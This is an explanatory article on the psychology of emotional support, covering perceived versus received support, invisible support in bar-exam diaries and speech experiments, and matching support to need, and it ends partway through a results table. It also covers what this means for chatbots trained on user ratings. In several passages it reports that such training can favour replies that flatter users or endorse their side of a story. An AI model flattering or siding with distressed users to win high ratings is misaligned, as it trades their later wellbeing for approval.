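# Emotional support that people rate highly and support that helps them: the psychology, and what it means for AI trained on user ratings

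## What emotional support is and how its help is measured

Emotional support is help with the distress that a bad event causes. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s as part of social support, mostly among partners, friends and relatives. The provider, meaning the person or system that gives the support, can now also be an AI chatbot. A chatbot's developer can ask the recipient right away whether a reply was good and train the system on the answers. Long before chatbots, psychologists were studying how closely recipients' judgments of support match how well they cope later, and the results are mixed.

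Suppose someone writes that their closest friend of eight years has stopped answering messages, and that they just heard she held a birthday dinner without them. The person receives four replies.

- Comfort: "I'm so sorry. Eight years is a long time, and of course this hurts."
- Reframing: "You don't know yet why she has gone quiet. It may have more to do with her life at the moment than with anything about you."
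- Endorsement: "She has treated you appallingly. You did nothing wrong, and she was never a real friend."
- Practical help: "Would it help to ask her what happened? Here is a draft of a short message."

Many papers use "socio-affective support" for comfort and "cognitive support" or "reappraisal" for reframing. Comfort and endorsement are easy to confuse because both sound warm. Comfort accepts how the sender feels, while endorsement accepts the sender's account of what happened and who is to blame. That account may be right, but the provider here cannot check it.

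Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether these kinds of support occur independently of each other. They had two AI judges score 8,930 replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit posts by people venting or seeking advice. The judges looked for nine behaviours, and a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which behaviours tend to occur together, sorted these into three groups. "Soothe" covers calling the feelings understandable, calming them and affirming the person's worth. "Reframe" covers offering another interpretation, explaining why the reaction is normal and gently disputing the person's moral view of events. "Endorse" is slightly broader than agreement, covering agreeing with the person about causes, agreeing about other people's conduct and heightening the emotional tone. Endorse was almost uncorrelated with Soothe (.04) and with Reframe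 (−.10), so a reply's warmth barely predicted whether it took the user's side. All the replies came from one model, and comfort and agreement may well occur together more often in support from human friends.

Older research divides support differently. The National Cancer Institute's overview *Social Support* describes a coding system that trained observers use to count four kinds of supportive act in a conversation: emotional support (expressing sorrow at the person's distress), esteem support (giving positive feedback), informational support (suggesting a course of action) and tangible support (offering to do a task). Practical help covers the informational and tangible acts. The system has no category for endorsement, and an observer would probably count "you did nothing wrong" as esteem support. Older findings about "emotional support" may therefore mix comfort with agreement.

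### Perceived and received support

Perceived support is the belief that help would be available if needed. On the Interpersonal Support Evaluation List, a common questionnaire, people mark how true they find statements such as "There are several people that I trust to help solve my problems." Received support, which the National Cancer Institute and many papers call enacted support, is help that somebody gave, as reported by the recipient, the provider or an observer. The usual questionnaire for it is the Inventory of Socially Supportive Behaviors (ISSB), which lists 40 acts, from expressing concern for the person's well-being to giving them more than $25. People mark how often others did each one, typically over the past month. The person with the silent friend could easily score high on perceived support and low on received support if they were sure that a brother would come round if asked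 but had no call from anyone all week.

The evidence that people who get more help cope better is patchy, and this puzzle started much of the research. Wethington and Kessler (1986), in *Perceived support, received support, and adjustment to stressful life events*, analysed a large national survey and found that perceived support generally predicted how people adjusted better than received support did. They also found signs that received support may work through perceived support, so that help matters largely because it leaves people believing more will come. Their data came from a single point in time, and they called the results provisional.

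Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Social support and psychological adjustment* (2024), a synthesis of 60 meta-analyses covering over 2,700 studies and 2.1 million participants, found a correlation of r = .24 between all types of support and adjustment, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the six meta-analyses that controlled for other relevant factors, the correlation was .17. The link was stronger for perceived support. *How does perceived social support relate to human thriving* (Yeo, Lansford and Rudolph, 2025) reviewed 604 studies of perceived support alone. According to *How Social Support Fuels Human Thriving* (2025), a summary from Duke University's population research institute (DUPRI), the associations with health, schooling and work held over time as well as at a single moment.

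Individual acts of help have a worse record than perceived support. In *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*, Shrout, Bolger and colleagues list several studies in which specific supportive behaviours had no effect on well-being, and others in which recipients felt worse afterwards. They call this contrast "one of the important puzzles in the social support literature".

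Received and perceived support are only loosely related. In *The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support*, Haber, Cohen and colleagues (2007) collected every study they could find that measured received support with the ISSB and also measured perceived support. Across 24 correlations from 23 sources, the average was r = .32, or .35 after a correction for measurement error, and single studies ranged from .01 to .64. An average of that size means that the two measures share only 10 to 15% of their variance, too little for received help to be the main reason people feel supported. The average was .45 when perceived support was measured with the Interpersonal Support Evaluation List and .28 when it was measured with a scale of satisfaction with support. Even these figures are probably too high, since the same people filled in both forms.

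Poor memory for who did what is an unlikely explanation. Haber and colleagues cite a study in which recipients' and providers' ISSB answers about the same relationship correlated at .75, which suggests that people know reasonably well what others did for them. The pairs agreed less well about perceived support.

There are several compatible explanations. The simplest is that people in trouble get more help. Someone whose friend has just ended the friendship gets more calls than someone having an ordinary week, and is also sadder, so help and sadness rise together even if every call does some good. Barrera, who led the ISSB's development, regards it as a measure of "support mobilization", according to notes in Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Inventory of Socially Supportive Behaviors (ISSB)* (2017). Such a measure should rise when people are in trouble.

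Perceived support also reflects the person who answers. Uchino (2009) proposed that a warm early family life gives people confidence in others' help, along with self-esteem, social skills and a sense of control, any of which could explain better health later. According to the National Cancer Institute, when people rate each of their supporters separately, roughly 15% of the variation reflects the rater's personality and roughly 55% reflects the particular relationship. Personality accounts for a larger share when people give a single rating for all their supporters. Observers agree little about how supportive the same provider is, so their judgment depends largely on the observer's taste.

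The help itself may also be the wrong kind, come when nobody needs it, or make the recipient feel incapable. *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect* sampled people's moods during daily life and found lower negative mood after recent practical help, but no such link with the amount of practical help a person got on average. The effect may depend on whether the recipient needed the help. Some of the most discussed results concern invisible support, which the recipient does not notice or does not see as help.

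Two points from this research carry over to users' ratings of chatbots. More acts of support do not reliably mean better adjustment, and people's judgments of support reflect much besides the acts. The National Cancer Institute's overview describes one likely reason, which is that people judging how supportive someone is rarely recall particular things that person did and rely on whatever overall impression comes to mind first. These findings do not by themselves show that ratings of support mislead, because a user who gives a chatbot's reply five stars is judging help just received, which is different from having general confidence in friends and family.

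### Four things that "helpful" can mean

Studies of support report that it "helped" on the strength of quite different measurements. In the example they look like this.

| Measure | What it would be for the person whose friend dropped them | When | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | "I liked that reply and would want more like it" | During the conversation or just after | The recipient, or an outside reader |
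| Rated helpfulness | "That reply helped me" | During the conversation or just after | The recipient, or an outside reader |
| Mood right after | Less sadness and anger than before writing | Minutes to hours | The recipient |
| Later outcome | Less distress when the friend's name comes up; the message sent; other friendships kept going | Days to months | The recipient, sometimes a partner, clinician or observer |

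Liking and rated helpfulness are both ratings people give right after receiving support. Relief is an improvement in mood right after support. Recovery is lower distress when the person recalls the event or faces it again, and is one of several later outcomes worth measuring.

Liking is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the most open to influence from things other than help, such as tone, flattery or the pleasure of hearing that one is in the right. Rated helpfulness seems closer to measuring help, but recipients rate a reply before they know how the next month will go, so the rating is partly a forecast. It may also reflect how helpful the reply sounded. *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) compared a comforting reply, a reframing reply and no reply after people had disclosed a stressful event. Participants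 evaluated the comforting replies positively, but only the reframing reply lowered distress among those who had written about their emotions, and neither reply made a difference among those who had already tried to see the event differently in their writing. Outside readers are even less able to judge whether a reply helped, because they have no distress of their own for it to relieve.

When people rate their mood right after support, they are at least reporting on their own state. Shrout and colleagues followed couples while one partner prepared for the bar exam, and had people rate words such as "sad", "discouraged" and "hopeless" from 1 to 5, morning and evening. But a rating taken right after support can miss later effects. Shrout and colleagues argue that a blow to someone's confidence may show within seconds, while a feeling of being in the provider's debt may take hours or days to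 set in, and the benefit of a warm exchange may appear only after the good night's sleep it made possible. People also tend to write for support at their worst moment and would often feel somewhat better an hour later with no reply, so without a comparison group, a fall in distress is weak evidence that the support helped.

Shrout and colleagues describe earlier work from their group in which support, on average, left recipients feeling closer to their partner but in lower spirits. This average partly came from combining people who only felt closer with people who only felt worse, but a number of people experienced both. For them, whether support appeared to help on a given evening would have depended on whether they were asked about the relationship or their mood.

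By help, most people mean later outcomes, which are the hardest to tie to a particular conversation. Someone upset about a quarrel may feel better because the friend rang up and apologised. The people who feel worst may also stop answering the researchers. Present mood affects what people remember, so diary researchers ask daily. Shrout and colleagues discarded the 12% of diary entries not completed on the right day, and also analysed mood on waking, before the next day's events could affect it. Some outcomes can be measured without self-report. *Regulatory Effectiveness of Social Support*, which combines eight studies, examines how well support serves the recipient's own efforts to manage a situation. Recipients whose support did this well were more motivated to do well in a stressful speech, and more motivated recipients gave better speeches. This kind of effectiveness predicted such outcomes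 better than perceived responsiveness did. Perceived responsiveness is roughly the sense that the provider understands and cares, and it is closer to what makes people like a reply.

### Reward models and the number of people affected

A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Developers collect ratings, or choices between two replies to the same message, and train the reward model to reproduce them, so that it can score new replies without further human ratings. During the chatbot's training, the reward model scores its replies, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to produce more of the kinds of reply that score highly. If the raters favoured endorsement, the chatbot will tend to tell the person with the silent friend that the friend behaved appallingly. How that person is doing a month later doesn't affect the training unless somebody measures it and includes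 it in the score. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults were using them for emotional support or advice in February 2026, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share at one in five among those under 30. Chi and colleagues cite another 2026 estimate that nearly a quarter of US adults use them for "mental health support". In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and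 4% daily.

Much of the variation in these estimates comes from who was counted and what they were asked. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31%, but only among regular users of language models, and its question included help with decisions. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI use it for mental health support, as do almost half of users in severe psychological distress. The figure for distressed users matters most for training on ratings, because it suggests that many of the people who rely on these systems for support are among those least able to cope with bad support.

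Young people are the best documented group. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is about 8.2 million people, and close to the 19.8% who had received professional counselling. Of these users, 63% had told nobody, so for most of them no parent or clinician could notice whether the advice helped. 92% of these users called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter users rather than the quality of the advice.

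## Bar exam diaries and speech experiments: support that goes unnoticed

People who feel supported generally do well, but studies of coping often fail to find a benefit from individual acts of help. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) examined one possible explanation in *Invisible support and adjustment to stress*. Help may do some good, but awareness of receiving it may cause distress that partly cancels the benefit. Recipients can report only the help they noticed, so studies that rely on their reports miss the help that doesn't cause this distress. If this explanation is right, support is most effective when the recipient doesn't recognize it as support.

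Testing the idea requires a second person who knows about help the recipient missed, so Bolger and colleagues collected reports from both members of each couple.

### The bar exam diaries

Each of the 68 couples included a recent law graduate preparing for the New York State bar exam, which graduates must pass to practise law. The exam suits this kind of research because everyone faces the same event on the same known date, stress builds over several weeks beforehand, and the stakes are real. Shrout and colleagues, who later repeated the study with a larger sample, note that nearly 30% of candidates fail, that results are published in print and online, and that many candidates need to pass to get steady legal work.

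Each day during the month before the exam, the examinees recorded their mood and whether their partner had given them emotional support. The partners recorded whether they had given any. The later study used a very similar procedure, in which participants answered yes or no about support "for a worry, problem, or difficulty in the past 24 hours". Nobody recorded what the partners said or did.

The examinee's and partner's answers together give four kinds of day. In the table, r is the change in the next day's predicted mood when the examinee reports receiving support, and p is the change when the partner reports giving it.

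| | Examinee reports receiving support | Examinee reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner reports giving support** | Visible support: r + p | Invisible support: p |
| **Partner reports giving none** | Support that only the examinee reports: r | No support: 0 |

Bolger and colleagues found that many of the supportive acts that partners reported did not appear in the recipients' diaries. For example, a partner who takes over the cooking for a week, or who mentions over dinner that a friend failed half the practice tests and still passed the exam, may count this as support for an anxious examinee. The examinee may enjoy the dinner and the story without recording either as support.

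Examinees tended to be more anxious and more depressed the day after they reported receiving emotional support, so r was positive for both moods. After adjusting for the examinees' reports, the analysis found that they tended to be less depressed the day after their partners reported giving support, so p was negative for depressed mood. Predicted depressed mood was therefore lowest the day after invisible support, which the partner reported giving but the examinee did not report receiving.

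The prediction for invisible days is indirect. The model, as Shrout and colleagues describe it in their later study, adds the effects of the two reports and has no extra term for their combination. The figure for p therefore draws on days when the examinee noticed the support as well as days when they didn't. The analysis estimates a benefit associated with giving and a cost associated with noticing, and infers from these how someone should feel after getting support they didn't notice.

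Shrout, Herman and Bolger (2006), in *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment*, examined the same 68 couples, adding practical support and three more moods (anger, fatigue and vigour). Emotional support that the examinee noticed was associated with more anger the next day, as well as more anxiety and depressed mood. But the study found no sign that invisible emotional support helped with anger, fatigue or vigour, so its apparent benefit was narrower than the general idea of invisible support suggests.

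Practical support had a different pattern. Examinees who reported receiving it were not significantly worse off on any of the moods the next day. When partners reported giving it, examinees were less tired and more vigorous the next day, roughly as one would expect if the partner had done the shopping and left them a free evening. Since the same examinees noticed practical help without any clear harm, it is hard to say that noticing help is harmful in general.

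### Bad days bring support

The obvious objection, as with received support in general, is that people get help because they feel bad. If an examinee does terribly on a practice test on Tuesday and their partner consoles them that evening, the examinee may still be miserable on Wednesday, however good the consoling was. Psychologists call this reverse causation, because the distress causes the support.

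Bolger and colleagues addressed this by using each day's support to predict the next day's mood, adjusting for mood on the first day. In effect, this compares equally bad days with and without support to see which are followed by worse moods. If the first day's low mood explains both the support and the next day's low mood, adjusting for it should remove most of the apparent harm from support.

The remaining possibility is that something else affects support and later mood separately. As the exam approaches, partners offer more support and examinees get more distressed, which could make support look harmful. Weekends could make it look helpful, because couples have more leisure and spend more time together, so there is more support and less distress. Shrout and colleagues adjusted for days to the exam and for weekends in their 2006 analysis, and the results stayed essentially the same.

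Seidman, Shrout and Bolger (2006) then used simulations to test the method. They generated artificial data with known causes and checked whether the usual analysis would wrongly find that support was harmful. In one version, distress led to support. In another, an outside event, such as major bad news, caused both. According to Shrout and colleagues, the analysis held up well against reverse causation. Outside events were "more threatening", since they could make support falsely appear harmful, but the simulations suggested that they were an implausible explanation for effects as large as those in the diaries.

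This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. The answer on outside events is weaker because it depends on the effects being large, so it wouldn't work for a similar finding with small effects. Adjusting for today's mood could also miss some events. If an examinee has a full-length practice exam on Wednesday, the partner may offer reassurance on Tuesday, while the examinee is still fairly calm, and the examinee may not become anxious until the next morning.

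Mood may also affect which support examinees report. An examinee who is struggling has more reason to notice a kind word and remember it in the evening, or to count as support a hug they might not think to record on a good day. The partner's diary is a second record of what happened, but it doesn't show why the examinee noticed support on one day and missed it on another. If people notice support mainly when they need it, invisible support will tend to fall on their better days and look more effective than it is. Adjusting for mood on the evening of the report removes some of this bias, but a few mood words don't fully capture how someone is doing.

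### A larger study with a different result

Shrout and colleagues designed the later study to settle some of these questions. In the summers of 2001 to 2003 they contacted more than 100 law schools across the continental United States, and the schools that agreed invited over 15,000 students. Couples had to be married or living together for at least six months, with only one partner taking the July exam. Both partners filled in diaries every morning and evening, from five weeks before the exam until a week after it. The final analysis covered 312 examinees, more than four times as many as in the earlier study, and used only the period up to the exam.

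They first repeated the earlier analysis as closely as possible, predicting the next evening's mood. They then looked at mood the next morning. Finally, they looked at mood on the same evening, adjusting for the examinee's mood that morning, the number of stressful events that day and whether the examinee had also supported the partner.

The table gives the statistically significant results for emotional support. Moods run from 0 to 4, so the differences are small.

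| Mood measured | When the examinee reported receiving support | When the partner reported giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Same evening | Anger −0.05, vigour +0.06 | Anger +0.05, anxiety +0.05, depressed mood +0.08, fatigue +0.06 |
| Next morning | None | Anger +0.07, anxiety +0.11, depressed mood +0.12, fatigue +0.16 |
| Next evening | Vigour +0.09 | Anxiety +0.10, fatigue +0.10 |

This is close to the reverse of the original finding. In the first study, examinees felt worse after support that they noticed and better after support that their partners reported giving. In the larger study, noticed support was associated with slightly better mood on some measures, and support that partners reported giving was associated with worse mood at all three times. Some results hinted at the original harm from noticed support, such as somewhat higher anxiety, but they were not statistically significant.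 Shrout and colleagues write in the published abstract that they "failed to replicate the invisible support pattern".

They checked whether poor data could explain the failure, but the data looked sensible in other ways, with moods getting worse as the exam approached and improving at weekends. They had also used the old statistical model for the first analysis, to rule out a new model as the cause of the difference. They concluded that the results differed because of the couples, not the method of analysis. They withdrew the "simple take home message" that unnoticed emotional support has special benefits, but still thought that skilful, unobtrusive support could help some people.

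The researchers also tested whether support had any effect the next day beyond its association with mood on the same day. Of 20 combinations of support type, reporter and mood, only one was significant, about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Any relationship between support and mood seems to occur mostly within the same day. An analysis that predicts the next evening's mood, as the original one did, may therefore pick up only a weak trace of what happened the night before.

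But moving the measurements closer together makes reverse causation a problem again. An examinee can wake up in a good mood, have an awful afternoon, get support at six and report low spirits at ten. Adjusting for the morning's mood doesn't help, and a count of stressful events captures only part of how bad the afternoon was. The simplest explanation for the new result may be that partners give support when they see that the examinee is upset. The simulations are less reassuring for these smaller effects, because they left out outside causes on the grounds that the earlier effects were large.

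The mismatch between the two partners' reports has another possible explanation. A partner may try to help in a way that the examinee experiences as nagging or an interruption. The partner would then record giving support, the examinee would record receiving none, and the examinee would feel worse. In the diaries, this would look the same as invisible support, even though the attempt wasn't subtle. Because the diaries contain only yes-or-no answers, they can't show how often this happened.

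Practical support again did a little better. On days when partners reported giving it, examinees were less depressed that evening (−0.06), and examinees who noticed it had more vigour (+0.06). But unlike in the first study, examinees who noticed practical support were more anxious the following evening.

Examinees also varied around the average in how their morning anxiety, fatigue and vigour responded to emotional support they had noticed the day before, and some seem to have benefited while others got worse. Shrout and colleagues point out that couples who volunteer for a diary study are probably happier together than most, so the real differences would be larger than the ones they measured.

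### The speech experiments

Random assignment avoids the problem that people get more support on bad days, because the researcher decides who gets help. Bolger and Amarel (2007) ran three experiments with a total of 257 undergraduate women who believed they were about to give an impromptu speech that others would evaluate. Another student present was secretly working for the researchers.

In two of the experiments, the help was practical advice. In the visible version, the other student told the participant that a good talk should "summarize what you're going to say at the beginning" and finish with a strong conclusion. In the invisible version, the student told the experimenter "I've got a question" and presented the same advice as something she wanted to check, so the participant heard it without being offered help. Other participants got no advice. The remaining experiment used emotional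 support, in the form of direct or indirect reassuring comments.

The women who got invisible support reported the least distress. Visible support raised distress in some comparisons and made no difference in others. Shrout and colleagues report that in the three experiments combined, distress rose more with visible support than with invisible support or no support.

These results are much harder to explain by reverse causation. The women had not asked for help, and only by chance would those who got it openly have been having a worse day than the others. The advice was also equivalent, so the results can't be explained by people noticing worse help more. The experiments found a harmful effect of openly given practical advice that the first diary study had not found. One reason may be that advice on how to give a talk bears directly on the speaker's ability, while doing an examinee's laundry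 implies nothing about their knowledge of the law.

Bolger and Amarel tested two explanations for why visible help can do harm. The first was that it suggests to the recipient that she can't cope. If a stranger tells a woman who is waiting to speak how to give her speech, she may reasonably conclude that she looks as if she needs the advice. The second was that open advice leads her to compare herself unfavorably with the adviser, who seems to know more about speeches. They found considerable evidence for the first explanation and none for the second.

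Part of this evidence came from a mediation analysis, which checks whether the difference between two conditions shrinks after accounting for a third measure. The benefit of invisible practical advice shrank, but did not disappear, after accounting for the women's confidence in their own abilities. So invisible advice seems to have worked partly by leaving their confidence intact. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of distress between conditions, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of advice women received but not their confidence. A woman who is calmer for some other reason will probably also feel more capable.

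The two versions of the advice differed in more than whether the participant recognised them as help. A student who asks the experimenter whether her plan is right shows that she is unsure too, which may comfort the participant, while a student who gives advice directly shows no such doubt. The lack of evidence for the comparison explanation counts somewhat against this possibility, but the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of not noticing help from the effect of hearing it from someone who is also unsure.

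It is also a long way from a few minutes with a stranger to a month with a partner. Shrout and colleagues say that the experiments were "silent" about what happens in intimate relationships, where other costs are possible. They list several:

- The partner may give support so awkwardly that it amounts to an unpleasant exchange.
- The recipient may feel in the partner's debt.
- Help may make the recipient feel less in charge of their own life.
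- The support may simply be the wrong kind, so that the chance to help is lost.

The 312-examinee study offers a little evidence about feelings of debt. On days when examinees gave emotional support as well as receiving it, the support they received went with an especially large drop in anger and fatigue. Giving something back may have removed the feeling of owing, but the same pattern would appear if couples give each other more support on evenings when they are getting on well. The timing fits debt less well, because a feeling of debt should set in slowly and almost none of the effects lasted into the next day.

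The idea that help implies inability can explain why support that people notice might hurt, but not why examinees in the larger study felt worse when only their partners reported support. People who don't know they are being helped can't take the help as a judgment of their competence. Either the examinees noticed something and didn't call it support, or their distress came before the support.

### Other attempts to find the effect

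Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "invisible" support in a diary. *Social Support and Common Dyadic Coping in Couples' Dyadic Management*, the plan for a study of couples living with type 2 diabetes, describes two ways of calculating it. Some researchers count a day as invisible support if the partner reports giving support and the recipient reports none. Others subtract the amount the recipient reports receiving from the amount the partner reports giving, and set negative results to zero. The plan repeats a common criticism that invisible support is "merely calculated" from self-reports and may not correspond to anything that happened.

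The criticism seems fair. When a partner reports giving support and the examinee reports receiving none, the partner may have helped so tactfully that the examinee didn't notice. But the examinee may also have forgotten the help or seen it as ordinary affection, or the partner may have exaggerated. People who recommend invisible support mean the tactful kind, and the other explanations give no reason to expect any benefit from it.

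Researchers can avoid this by watching the support themselves. In one laboratory study, 85 couples spent seven minutes discussing something one partner wanted to change about themselves, such as managing time better or exercising more. Observers scored recordings of the conversations for how much subtle and overt support the other partner gave. Subtle support included talking about one's own experience or a third person's, and keeping the conversation equal so that neither person was clearly the helper. For practical support, recipients' anger and anxiety fell most, and their confidence in their own abilities rose most, when observers saw a lot of subtle help but recipients reported getting little.

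This supports the original idea better than the diaries do, because observers could confirm that the help took place. It also suggests that the provider's skill and the recipient's lack of awareness both matter, since the amount of practical support that observers saw did not by itself predict changes in anger or confidence. But the researchers did not assign anyone to give subtle support, so couples who are good at it may differ in other ways. The recipient's problem was also milder than a bar exam.

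Diary studies have continued to give mixed results. *Does support need to be seen?* (2018) combined three of them, with 322 married couples. On days when people received visible support, they were more satisfied with their relationship but also more anxious. Invisible support had no significant association with either on the same day, but people who had received it were more satisfied with the relationship the next day. In the third study, they were also happier with the time they spent with their spouse and with helpful things the spouse did, such as household chores.

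The harm of visible support to mood appeared again in these couples, at least for anxiety, but the reported benefit of invisible support differed from the one in 2000. Invisible support avoided a harm and was followed by a better view of the relationship, but it did not make people feel better on the day. Someone who expected it to relieve distress would consider this at most half a replication.

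*Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment* found that people who received more support were less depressed and had a stronger sense of purpose in life, while invisible support had no overall effect on depression. When women received more support, both they and their husbands had fewer depressive symptoms, but there was no such link for support that men received. One possible reason these results differ from those of the bar exam research is that couples go through infertility treatment together, and comfort from a spouse doesn't imply that the other person is failing at a task. The paper puts more weight on gender and suggests that women may be more used to accepting support.

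More recent work has not settled the matter. The 2025 study of moods during daily life, *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect*, asked people only about practical support they knew they had received, so it could not compare visible with invisible help. It suggests that a lot of practical help over a long period might leave people feeling inadequate or angry, which is close to Bolger and Amarel's explanation, but leaves this for future studies to test.

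### When help needs to go unnoticed

Zee and Bolger's 2019 review, *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, is more moderate than the original diary study. Zee and Bolger write that visible support "can sometimes" have unintended negative effects, and that invisible support is "often" more beneficial because it can avoid them. They treat when people need invisible support and why it works as separate questions. They also define invisible support as support the provider gives indirectly enough that the recipient doesn't interpret it as help. This definition is closer to the speech experiments than to the diaries, where the researchers knew only that two people had given different answers.

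If visible help hurts by casting doubt on someone's ability, invisible help should matter most when that ability is in question and the person is already unsure of it. A student about to speak in front of judges fits this well, and so does someone taking the bar exam. A person whose friend has stopped answering messages might fit less well, unless they have started to wonder whether they are bad at keeping friends. There should be less reason to hide help from people who want it, and visible support can do good when it fits a need. In *When visibility matters* (2013), highly distressed people who received more visible emotional support thought their conversation had gone better.

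Personality also matters. In 2018, Zee, Bolger and three colleagues reported that direct support was more beneficial for people with a strong drive to get moving on their goals. They may hear advice mainly as a way to get started and care less about what it implies. Together, the findings make it hard to defend a general rule in favour of invisible support. The experiments give good reason to think that the same advice can do more harm when it is presented as help, but they don't show that it will for most people or most kinds of trouble.

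### What a rating can't credit

Even a modest version of the finding is a problem for ratings. People who rate how helpful somebody was can only give credit for what they recognise as help. If support works partly because the recipient doesn't see it as support, their rating will leave out its benefit, however honest and careful they are. Asking more people doesn't fix this, since they all lack the same information.

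In *When visibility matters*, invisible emotional support was not associated with how supported people felt or how successful they thought the discussion had been, but people who received more of it later achieved more of their goals. A researcher who looked only at the ratings taken around the conversation would have concluded that this support did nothing.

Support that goes unnoticed may still affect other ratings. Recipients can report feeling calmer without knowing why, so a mood rating could pick up a benefit that a helpfulness rating misses. The married couples in *Does support need to be seen?* were more satisfied with their relationship the day after invisible support, which suggests that people do give their spouse some credit later, in a general form. But greater satisfaction with the relationship does little to show which of the previous day's remarks helped.

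That kind of question matters for a reward model, which has to learn which replies to score highly. Chatbot conversations differ from the diaries because people who write to a chatbot about their troubles usually know they are asking for help and read every word of the answer. Whether an AI could or should help them without their noticing is a separate question. But a reply may still contain something useful that the reader doesn't see as help, such as a passing remark that makes the problem seem more ordinary. If users rate only the help they recognise, such a remark won't raise a reply's score, and training on those ratings won't favour it.

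If Bolger and Amarel had asked each woman in their speech experiments to rate how helpful the other student had been, the ratings might have favored the support that helped less. A woman who overheard the student's question to the experimenter would have had little reason to give a high rating, since as far as she knew the student was asking only for herself. A woman who got the same advice directly might well have given four stars out of five for a clear and sensible tip, even though she was more nervous about her speech than the woman who thought nobody had helped her.

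## Couples and cancer patients: matching support to need

Help can also fail because it is the wrong kind, such as tips for someone whose mother has just died or a hug for someone whose tax return is due at midnight. Goldsmith (2010), in *Reexamining Matching Models of Social Support*, gives this as one explanation for the poor record of individual acts of help. In many early studies, researchers treated bereaved, ill and unemployed people as though they were all stressed in the same way, and overlooked whether the support suited each person's problem. The harm from unsuitable help could then cancel out the benefit of suitable help in the average results.

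### The optimal matching model

The best-known account of which support suits which problem is the optimal matching model, which the psychologists Cutrona and Russell proposed in 1990. *Stressors Disclosed on Reddit by Caregivers of Older Adults and Social Support*, a 2025 analysis of caregivers' posts, describes the model's two kinds of support. Action-facilitating support is information and practical help, which can remove the cause of the stress. Nurturant support is sympathy, esteem and a sense of belonging, which help the person bear it. In the model, action-facilitating support suits problems the person can control, and nurturant support suits problems they can't. For example, a student who is behind with an essay should get help planning it, and a widower should get company.

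The reasoning comes from a general theory of stress summarised in the National Cancer Institute overview. Stress harms people when they see a situation as bad and don't cope with it adequately. Support should therefore protect them only if it changes how they see the situation or improves how they cope. When something can be done about the problem, coping largely means doing it, and otherwise it means managing one's feelings.

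Cutrona defined the most beneficial support as the kind that best prevents damage to physical or mental health. The model is therefore about outcomes, and people may not like the support that suits their problem. But some studies testing the model have measured how much people liked the support. In one early test, 60 married people each told their spouse about something stressful. Observers rated how controllable the problem was and counted five kinds of support in the spouse's replies. Spouses gave information most often when the stressed person had a lot of control, which fits the model. But information was the only kind of support that recipients evaluated differently depending on control. They valued emotional support about equally in both situations, contrary to the model's prediction. It also mattered whether the spouse could do anything about the problem. The researchers concluded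 that the evidence for the model was limited. Even the part that held up concerned how people judged the help, and the study did not measure how they got on afterwards.

The speech experiments also fit the model poorly. Giving a speech is among the most controllable stressful events, so under the model, advice on how to do it is the right type of help. Yet openly given advice left the women no calmer, and in some comparisons more distressed, which suggests that the right type of help can still do harm if the provider delivers it badly.

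Many problems are also only partly controllable. The person whose friend has stopped answering can write to her but can't make her reply. A cancer patient can learn to manage nausea but can't undo the diagnosis. A supporter can use the model to choose a kind of help for each part of such a problem, but not to decide which part to deal with at a given moment.

A provider can match support to a person's problem, to what they need at that moment, or to what they ask for. Suppose the person with the silent friend writes at midnight, in tears, and asks for help wording an angry message. The problem is partly controllable, which is a reason for practical help. But the person may need comfort at that moment, and they asked for a draft. Support that matches one of these well may match another poorly, so evidence that one kind of matching works doesn't show that the others do.

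### Responsiveness in couples' diaries

In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable (2009) studied responsiveness, a kind of match to need that doesn't depend on whether the help is practical or emotional. Support is responsive when the provider understands, values and cares for the recipient. Maisel and Gable expected responsive support to do good whether or not the recipient noticed it.

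The researchers recruited 67 couples who lived together, with an average age of 25. Each night for two weeks, both partners filled in a short questionnaire before bed. They sealed it in an envelope and stamped the date and time across the seal, so nobody could fill in a week's forms on the last day. Participants recorded their mood and how close and secure they felt in the relationship. They also said whether they had told their partner about something bad that happened outside the relationship, such as trouble at work. If they had, they rated statements such as "My partner understood me". The partner rated matching statements about their own effort, such as "I tried to understand my partner".

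Both partners reported support on 683 days, only the recipient on 337, only the provider on 318 and neither on 538. The days when only the provider reported support count as invisible support, though in practice this meant that the provider remembered hearing about a concern and the recipient reported not having shared one.

When the analysis left out responsiveness, the results resembled those of the first bar exam diaries. On a scale from 1 to 5, estimated anxiety was 1.28 on days when nobody shared a concern, 1.73 when both partners reported support, and 1.35 when only the provider did. The difference between 1.28 and 1.35 was not statistically significant.

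Maisel and Gable then divided the days into above-average and below-average responsiveness. The table shows how outcomes differed from days when nobody shared a concern. On days when only one partner reported support, whether recipient or provider, that partner rated responsiveness.

| Outcome | Only recipient reports support, low responsiveness | Only recipient reports support, high responsiveness | Only provider reports support, low responsiveness | Only provider reports support, high responsiveness |
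|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.28 | No clear difference | +0.14 | No clear difference |
| Anxiety | +0.32 | +0.15 | +0.13 (borderline) | No clear difference |
| Feeling connected | −0.48 | +0.17 | −0.23 | No clear difference |
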